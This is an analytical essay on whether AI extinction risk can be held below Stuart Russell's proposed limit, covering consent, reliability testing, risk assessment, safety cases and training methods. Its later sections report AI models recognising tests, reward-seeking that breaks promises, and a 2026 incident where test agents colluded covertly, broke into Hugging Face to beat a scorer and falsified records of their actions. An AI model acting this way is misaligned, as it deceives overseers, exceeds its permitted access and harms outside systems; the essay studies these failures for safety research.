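A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Replying to a similar objection on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that studying the trade-offs can be useful whoever makes the decision.

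Häggström is right that companies have no authority to accept this gamble for everyone else. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them. But a majority could agree to a 5% risk or refuse a risk of 1 in a billion, so requiring consent doesn't by itself set a limit. Waiting would also lead to deaths among people who may not have agreed to wait. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

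Chauncey Starr found long ago that people accept about 1,000 times less risk when others impose it, which gives a rough idea of how much consent might matter. Dividing Jones's 1.9% to 4.9% by 1,000 gives a limit between 1 in 53,000 and 1 in 20,000. That range is far below the estimated risk from AI, but about 2,000 to 5,000 times higher than the limit Russell wants.

The benefits may also be shared much less equally than the risk, since extinction would kill everyone. Bostrom thinks that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing to gamble on higher living standards. Both assume that these people would get a share of the gains. Another commenter on LessWrong asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to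 about 40.0005, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to roughly 1 in 80,000.

That average can include people who gain nothing from AI, and they have no reason to accept any risk from it, even 1 in 100 million. Unequal gains could therefore support Russell's limit or a stricter one, but only if AI's benefits hardly spread at all. If the benefits spread widely, unequal gains are instead a reason to share them more fairly.

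### What delay could achieve

Neither Jones nor Bostrom gives companies much justification for hurrying at today's level of risk. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety research makes AI less dangerous, and that his calculations apply once no further improvement is possible. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's model to include economic growth without advanced AI and a pause for safety work. Growth from other sources weakens the case for taking a large risk on AI, because people still get richer without taking it.

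Delay may sacrifice little of AI's benefit. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a company that devotes all its computing power to safety research before it resumes work on more capable systems. Because its computing power doubles every six months, after a year's delay the company can match its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In Gan's main scenario, this reduces the chance of an irreversible loss of control from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, although they lose all of it over the first two.

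These figures are illustrative, because Gan based the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the research reduces risk slowly, the same protection takes longer. Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause could move development to military programmes or less careful countries, let computing power build up and cause a more dangerous surge afterwards, or become permanent.

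In Gan's scenario, a successful pause of a year or two would still leave a risk of 8%, which is millions of times Russell's limit. Gan also considers a risk ceiling of 1% a month, which the AI Futures Project has suggested for each company. That comes to about 11% a year, or 11 million times what Russell would allow.

Reducing the risk from 20% to 1 in 100 million would take about 24 years if safety research halved it each year, or about 160 years if research cut it by a tenth each year. Bostrom expects progress to slow as researchers solve the easier problems, so the reduction could take longer. After 160 years everyone now alive would be dead, so only someone who gave great weight to later generations could think the wait worthwhile.

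## Whether a developer could prove that the limit is met

Whatever limit a society chooses, someone has to show that a system meets it. Russell puts this burden on the developer, who should have to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, much as a new building has to pass inspection before anyone moves in. He contrasts AI with nuclear power on the same basis. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, his argument is that society tolerates a small risk of meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards.

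Engineers can estimate the rate of a rare failure by running the system long enough to see how often it fails, or by calculating the rate from the failure rates of the system's parts. Neither method can currently show that an advanced AI system has less than a 1 in 100 million chance per year of causing extinction.

### What testing can show

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per year, its chance of running for n years without a failure is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the test has to last about 3/λ years, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

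The rule is easy to satisfy for mild harms. In a January 2026 webinar, Russell suggested that people might accept an AI system impersonating a human once a month, according to the unsigned summary *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). Three months of realistic use without an impersonation would be enough to show that this limit is met. For a limit of 1 in 100 million per year, the test would take 300 million system-years (a system-year is one system running for one year).

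Running many copies at once doesn't help much, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same situations. A million copies therefore provide far fewer than a million separate tests. Russell's limit also covers all the copies together. If a million are in use and any one could cause the disaster, each copy's risk must stay below 1 in 100 trillion per year, and the test grows to 300 trillion copy-years. Testers also can't risk extinction to measure its likelihood, so they have to use sealed environments and look for lesser signs of danger.

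Aviation engineers met the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single failure would take 1.14 million years of testing on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

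They also asked whether fixing bugs during testing could shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The easy bugs are found first, and the rest take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

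Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what a person with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ years without a failure. For that person, the chance that it runs another t years without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After ten failure-free years, the chance of a failure in the eleventh is 1 in 11, and reducing that chance to 1 in 100 million takes about 100 million failure-free years. Someone with good independent reasons for confidence can claim a lower chance of failure, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons.

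A developer's record with earlier products is only modest evidence that its next one will be safe. By the same kind of calculation, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has an (n + 1) / (n + 2) chance of succeeding again. If a company's last ten models were all safe, the next would still have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. Even that estimate assumes the next model resembles the last ten, which is doubtful when the company is selling it as more capable.

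Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this helps, but point out that other doubts then become the main ones, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results judges them correctly. The correct output of a flight computer is usually well defined, but it is much harder to decide whether an AI agent's week of work on a company's network was harmless.

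### Calculating the risk from the parts

Nuclear engineers don't wait for enough meltdowns to count. A probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into steps that are common enough to measure, then puts them back together. Here is a simplified example, with invented numbers of a realistic size:

1. The analysts list the initiating events, meaning anything that could start an accident. One is the loss of power from the grid, which happens 0.03 times per reactor-year.
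2. For each initiating event they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. After a power cut, one of two diesel generators should start. If neither does, a steam-driven pump should cool the core. If the pump fails as well, the core is damaged.
3. For each safety system they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from its failure to the parts responsible. A generator fails if its starter is faulty (0.5%), its engine won't start (0.5%) or it stops too soon (1%). These add up to about 2%. Both generators have to fail, so the probability is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
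4. They multiply along the branch. If the pump fails 5% of the time, core damage by this route has a frequency of 0.03 × 0.0004 × 0.05, or 6 in 10 million per reactor-year.
5. They repeat this for the other initiating events and add up the results.

The method works because the industry has maintenance records for many pumps and engines. Designers can use these records to calculate the frequency of core damage without observing an accident, even when that frequency is far lower than reactors have run long enough to demonstrate.

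An analyst who tried this with a large neural network would lack most of the inputs:

| Input | Reactor | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | A long list, from the design and decades of incidents | No complete list of the ways people could lose control |
| Parts | Pumps, valves and generators with known jobs | Up to trillions of numbers set by training, most with no known job |
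| Failure rates | Records from many similar parts | No record of the failure that matters, and every new model is different |
| Definition of failure | The core overheats | Often a matter of judgement |
| Operating conditions | Mostly within the plant's design | Whatever users ask for and whatever tools the system can reach |

A neural network has no parts with known functions, and this is the hardest gap to fill. Engineers base the structure of a risk model on the machine's design, but nobody designs a neural network's internal workings in this way. Training adjusts its numbers until the outputs score well. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, compares the field to psychology more than engineering for this reason. In Paris in July 2024, Russell said he didn't know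 how to stop a system from doing something when nobody has the faintest idea how it does it. Chambers (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know*, passed the remark on to a mailing list of safety engineers and complained that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of the engineers' work.

An analyst can still draw an event tree around the model. Access controls, monitoring software and an off switch have known functions, and engineers can test them. But the tree also needs the probability that the model attempts something catastrophic and the probability that it gets past each barrier when it tries, and nobody has those numbers.

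### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying 2% by 2% in the reactor example is correct only if the two generators fail independently. If 5% of generator failures come from a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or a flood, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, which more than triples the frequency of core damage. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors at once.

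Independence matters even more in an AI calculation, because much of the low risk estimate comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose a company estimates that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, that a second AI system monitoring it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the attempt, and that human reviewers have a 1 in 100 chance of missing it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 100 million per year, which is Russell's limit. But if the monitor is a copy of the model, it may have the same blind spot or aims. If it misses every such attempt, the risk is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the limit.

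Software engineers once hoped to reach very high reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using a vote on their outputs. Butler and Finelli calculate the failure rate for three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1% per hour.

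John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one programmer mishandles an input, another is likely to as well. Two AI models trained on much the same text have even more in common than two programmers do.

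Engineers could easily miss the problem in testing. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. If engineers ran that system for 100 years, they would probably never see a joint failure.

Adversaries make it even harder to show that the limit is met. Earthquakes aren't aimed at a plant's weakest point, whereas malicious users search for inputs that get past an AI system's safeguards, a difference Russell acknowledged in his webinar. A prompt that would come up by chance once in a billion conversations hardly affects the average failure rate until someone finds it and posts it online. If the AI system itself had harmful aims, it could wait until the monitor was down and the reviewers were asleep, a combination that a fault tree treats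 as chance.

### Attempts to do it for AI

Several groups have tried to adapt these methods anyway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, gives assessors a systematic way to list hazards and trace how each could harm society. The probabilities still come largely from the assessors' judgement.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, went further with one kind of misuse. In December 2025 it published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model splits an attack into steps and estimates how much AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts and simulated experts supplied the estimates, using AI systems' scores on hacking tests as a guide. Researchers can later correct bad estimates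 by counting the victims and losses of cybercrime, but they have no such data for loss of control.

Other researchers have turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to specify what it covers. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four arguments that an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

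Inability is much the easiest of these to support, but the argument stops working as models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute has helped to write templates and sketches for such cases, and some companies now publish arguments of this kind about real products. In a pilot report published in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model to be "very low, but not completely negligible". Such a report is better than a bare assurance because outsiders can challenge its reasoning. But "very low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, so nobody can compare it with Russell's limit.

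*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Russell and colleagues, makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to replace estimates with proof. It calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system's behaviour satisfies the specification within the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't. In principle, such a bound could be the kind of number that Russell wants.

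So far, researchers have proved safety properties only for small systems or in narrow respects. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of 300-neuron networks for a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme led by Dalrymple, but nobody has produced a guarantee that a frontier model will not cause a catastrophe. Better automated proof-writing makes verification easier, but it doesn't provide a mathematical description of the world that includes human beings, or a definition of harm that covers everything people would object to.

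Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may differ from the real product and environment. If the description is wrong, even a flawless proof may not hold for the real product. To prove that a limit as low as Russell's is met, a developer would have to be almost certain that the description is accurate.

### Models that recognise a test

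Test results show how a system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution until the test was over. AI models can also behave differently when tested, even if nobody programmed them to.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. The 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that models now tell tests from real deployment more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

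Recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. The trained model's reasoning also included more mentions that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that such reasoning made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

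According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no glaring misconduct in preliminary tests but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's aims without substantial further experiments.

In July, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo told the New York City Council that the agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", yet coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to find out. The agents may have recognised the earlier evaluations and behaved well on purpose, or the evaluations may just have covered the wrong situations. In either case, good scores did not predict what the agents would do, and running the same tests for longer would not have fixed that.

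### The New York hearing

Kokotajlo spoke on 5 October 2026 at a council hearing on the risks of AI, the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked company representatives to quantify the danger. Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation, replied that he didn't have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him. Menin called the inability to quantify such serious risks "troubling at best", according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*.

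Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not put a number on the worst-case risk either, Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, stayed away despite a subpoena. Twin Cities News Talk's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), a weaker source because it is AI-assisted, adds that Menin called the OpenAI witness's answer "flippant" and that the companies could not guarantee their systems would always obey safeguards. The companies stressed that they were focused on safety and that their products were already improving people's lives, according to Izaguirre's (2026) Associated Press report, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*.

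Most of these witnesses worked on policy, but Anthropic had chosen Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). No measured figure exists, so a more technical panel would probably not have had one to offer either, and declining to invent one was arguably the honest answer.

The companies' reticence was still awkward, because some of the industry's leaders freely quote percentages in interviews, but a company that repeated one under official questioning would have to defend it. Former employees spoke more openly. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post in September had given no probability, told the council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction.

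### Whether an unprovable limit is a ban

If no developer can show that its system meets a limit, requiring proof before release would keep every system subject to that limit off the market. Russell says companies make a version of this objection when they argue that governments may not impose any requirement on risk because companies don't know how to comply with one. He replied in the January webinar that this argument "wouldn't go down too well" for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or airplanes.

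Russell then illustrated "the situation that we're in" by asking listeners to imagine that the aviation industry had bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aircraft. The regulator asks for proof of safety, and the companies answer that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work. They say the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and they accept no liability for this.

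The bird analogy is a good argument that a company shouldn't get lighter rules because it chose a method it doesn't understand. But the comparison makes real aviation look stricter than it is. According to the webinar summary, Russell said that aircraft engines must run for 80,000 hours without failure before certification, whereas the standard American endurance test lasts 150 hours. Even 80,000 hours would show only that an engine fails less than once in about 27,000 hours.

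Aviation software is an even more awkward precedent for Russell. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours excluded software faults. They later summed up the official approach as demanding a very low probability of failure and then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody could prove that the demand was met. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical electronics, which highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. AI companies could fairly say that Russell is asking for proof that other software industries have never had to provide.

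Aviation regulators can accept incomplete proof of safety because they can correct a mistake afterwards, which nobody could do if AI caused human extinction. Designers change airliners in fairly small steps, investigators study every crash, and millions of flights have built up a safety record that no test could have supplied in advance.

Littlewood and Strigini offer regulators three honest choices when a system can't be shown to meet its limit. They can allow it with limited confidence that it is safe, refuse it, or set a looser limit and publicly defend that as a political decision about acceptable risk. A looser limit would do little to make proof easier here. Even a limit of 1% per year, a million times looser than Russell's, would require 300 system-years without a failure, in conditions that match real use and with a system that doesn't detect that it is being tested. The companies'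 objection therefore applies to almost any numerical limit on extinction risk.

A strict limit would still allow some AI. A chess program plainly lacks the means to exterminate humanity, so its developer could show that it meets the limit without 300 million years of testing. Developers of other narrow or weak systems could make the same argument, and the burden would fall on those whose systems are too capable for it to work. People would dispute where that threshold lies, and general-purpose models are getting closer to it.

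Russell accepts much of this. He said in the webinar that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" may not be feasible, because the method doesn't support the guarantees people need. He wants developers to build AI in ways they understand. His own research on assistance games, in which a machine is uncertain what people want and defers to them, is meant to help. His standard would prohibit a method of building powerful AI until someone can make it safe or replace it. To companies whose most valuable products all depend on that method, this would feel much like a ban.

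## Building capable systems first and adding safety later

In New Delhi, Russell also criticised AI companies for building capable systems first and adding safety later. He had argued this at more length in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), where he called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because the phrase implies that the system is a given and safety researchers must cope with whatever they receive. He compared them to people who have to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe after it lands. A year later, in Shanghai, he urged developers to put safety ahead of competing over ever more advanced black boxes, according to Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*.

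Russell wants engineers to make AI "safe by construction", so that it needs no testing if they do the job right. That goes too far, since the designers of aircraft and reactors, whom he holds up as examples, also test their work. Suggesting that companies leave safety to the end is also slightly unfair. They work on it at several stages, though at some stages they can change less than Russell would like.

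### The stages of training

Training starts with a neural network whose adjustable numbers are random. In pretraining, a program feeds the network text from a huge collection, much of it from the internet, and changes the numbers slightly each time so that the network predicts the next word better. Eventually the network can continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a legal brief or a scam email.

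Developers can improve safety at this stage by choosing which text to train the model on. If they remove detailed instructions for making weapons, the model has less to reproduce, although a capable model may infer some of what is missing. But they can't remove lying, ambition and revenge without also removing most of history and literature.

Russell thinks that pretraining also gives models goals. The people who wrote the text had goals, so a network that imitates them well is likely to acquire similar goals and pursue them for itself. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. Marriage is a normal goal for a person but a deviant one for a machine. His November warning about a survival instinct in AI rests on the same argument.

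A pretrained model is an unreliable assistant, so the company next trains it on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Much of what users recognise as safety, including refusals to help with crimes, comes from this stage. The training changes how the model tends to behave but doesn't reliably remove its underlying abilities, so people keep finding prompts that get round the refusals.

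The company also trains the model on tasks, a process called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a very large number of problems, such as writing a program that passes a set of checks, and an automatic grader scores each attempt. Training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. This teaches models to work for hours without help. But the grader may check only the result, in which case a model that cheats successfully gets the same reward as one that does the work.

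The remaining safeguards operate outside the finished model. Filters block dangerous requests and answers, standing instructions tell the model what it must not do, and other AI systems monitor its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. These safeguards can stop an action, but they don't change the underlying model. Before release, the company also tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Tests can't establish a very low failure rate, but their results can lead a company to delay a release or go back to training.

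Russell's criticism is most convincing when applied to training on tasks. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this training can create bad tendencies, which the company then has to find and undo.

### Learning to please the grader

A model trained on graded tasks may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it has learned.

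Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training on tasks, none of which had received safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that contained false information about the grader. One copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and another would learn the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

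The experiment covered three harmless choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average over 14 coding tests, later snapshots followed the grader more than earlier ones did against each rival. When the documents set two of the rivals against each other, the results changed much less during training. The later snapshots had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just better at learning from documents.

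The researchers then tested less harmless behavior. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
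|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The 9% is in some ways more worrying than the 87%, because it shows that the late snapshot could keep its word, and usually did when it had learned that honesty would score well. A company that saw only this good behaviour might conclude that the model was honest. Further training could make the problem harder to see by teaching the model which kinds of dishonesty the grader penalises.

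The study followed only one training run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and the researchers had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably. The snapshots had no safety training, so we can't infer from the results how the released version of o3 behaved. Højmark and colleagues also tested two other models, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat. The pull of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and only from 2 to 15 in the other. The direction was the same, but nobody could predict the size of the effect for a new model from these numbers.

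### The Hugging Face break-in

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. The test's creators had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software.

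METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Within about four hours the agents had a method that could produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would disqualify answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked another company to get round that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have handed in their answers without the attack.

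Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to collect information for the others. That fits badly with Russell's idea that AI picks up a survival instinct from human writing. In this case, at least, the behaviour looks more like a result of training that rewards success.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports that reading. The company reviewed its training records and found that the models had cheated during training too. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar tricks more likely. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and in one run the agents also made more attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about equally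 common throughout that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

The impossible tasks made this worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board. Persistence makes a model valuable, but it also gives the model more time to find a way to cheat when it can't succeed legitimately.

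OpenAI replies that it had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software surrounding its commercial coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The company also says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

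This is good evidence that added safeguards can work, but they came too late to help. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so safeguards designed for customers didn't cover it. Russell alleges that the risk is at least 10 million times the acceptable level. If a hundredfold improvement applied to extinction risk, which nobody has shown, it would reduce that factor to 100,000, still far above the acceptable level.

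The outside investigation can't confirm OpenAI's figures. Three investigators spent six days on the company's premises and focused on a single week of events. They had so many long transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary under the same title, their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

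The investigators also found that agents had learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, which is a problem for anyone relying on monitoring. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications. All the falsifications the investigators saw were small and easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

Other AI companies have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its models had also breached real systems during tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

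### The case for building first

Companies can reasonably reply to Russell that nobody can study the faults of a system that doesn't exist. Højmark and colleagues found only a modest effect in the early snapshot of o3, so researchers who had worked only with weaker models might have missed it. They might also have missed agents that organise themselves by the hundred.

Training on human feedback is the companies' best example of safety and usefulness improving together. Paul Christiano and others developed it partly as safety research. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On one test, the feedback-trained models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as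 GPT-3. However, the technique helped turn language models into popular products, which intensified the race that Russell wants to slow down.

OpenAI follows an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches what goes wrong and uses the lessons to improve the next one. In 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In a 2025 explanation reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI described such caution as out of proportion to the model's power and attributed it to a mistaken belief that advanced AI would arrive in one sudden leap. If progress is gradual, each system gives useful practice for the next. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also assumes that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, which would let researchers test their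 safeguards along the way.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he also argued its statement favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Russell would instead require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends the approach with a recent example. When the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, failures appeared that its tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It published this account on 20 July, the same day it determined that its agents had probably attacked Hugging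 Face.

Learning from small failures works only if someone acts on them. In May, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. As the theory predicts, progress was gradual enough to provide warnings, but OpenAI missed their significance.

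No one could learn from a failure that caused extinction, so defenders of iterative deployment have to rely on three conditions: smaller failures will come first, people will be able to recognise them, and they will have the same causes as the fatal one. The first two conditions held for Hugging Face, at least in hindsight. The third is harder to judge, because a system capable of taking control might have good reason to behave well until it could succeed.

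Several imperfect safeguards can still reduce risk a lot together if they don't share a weakness. OpenAI's plan after the break-in calls for overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

The company's other measures come closer to what Russell wants. It paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios. It says it will include more examples of safe behaviour in pretraining, penalise bad methods as well as bad results when training on tasks, and set thresholds for intervening when a model starts to misbehave. These measures move safety work earlier, but the basic method is still to train a network that nobody fully understands and correct what looks wrong.

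### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's alternative is the assistance game. A person and a machine share a payoff that depends on what the person wants, but the machine doesn't know what that is and has to learn it from what the person does and permits. Training on human feedback also uses people's judgements, but it usually turns them into a fixed score that the model is trained to maximise. In an assistance game, the machine remains uncertain about what the person wants while it works, so it has a reason to ask before doing anything drastic.

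In the extreme case, it has a reason to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). To take a simple example, suppose that a machine is considering an action that would be worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can do one of three things:

- **Act at once.** This is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
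- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Propose the action and wait.** If the person judges correctly, they allow a good action and switch the machine off before a bad one. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine does best by waiting, even though no rule requires it to. A machine that was certain the action was good would expect to gain nothing by waiting, and might lose 10 if the person switched it off by mistake.

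If the person errs with probability e, they block a good action with probability 0.6e and allow a bad one with probability 0.4e. Either mistake lowers the payoff by 10, so waiting is worth 6 − 10e. That is more than 2, the value of acting without waiting, only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the machine would be wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should therefore defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would.

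This condition becomes harder to satisfy as the machine learns:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 9.998 | 9.999 | 0.01% |

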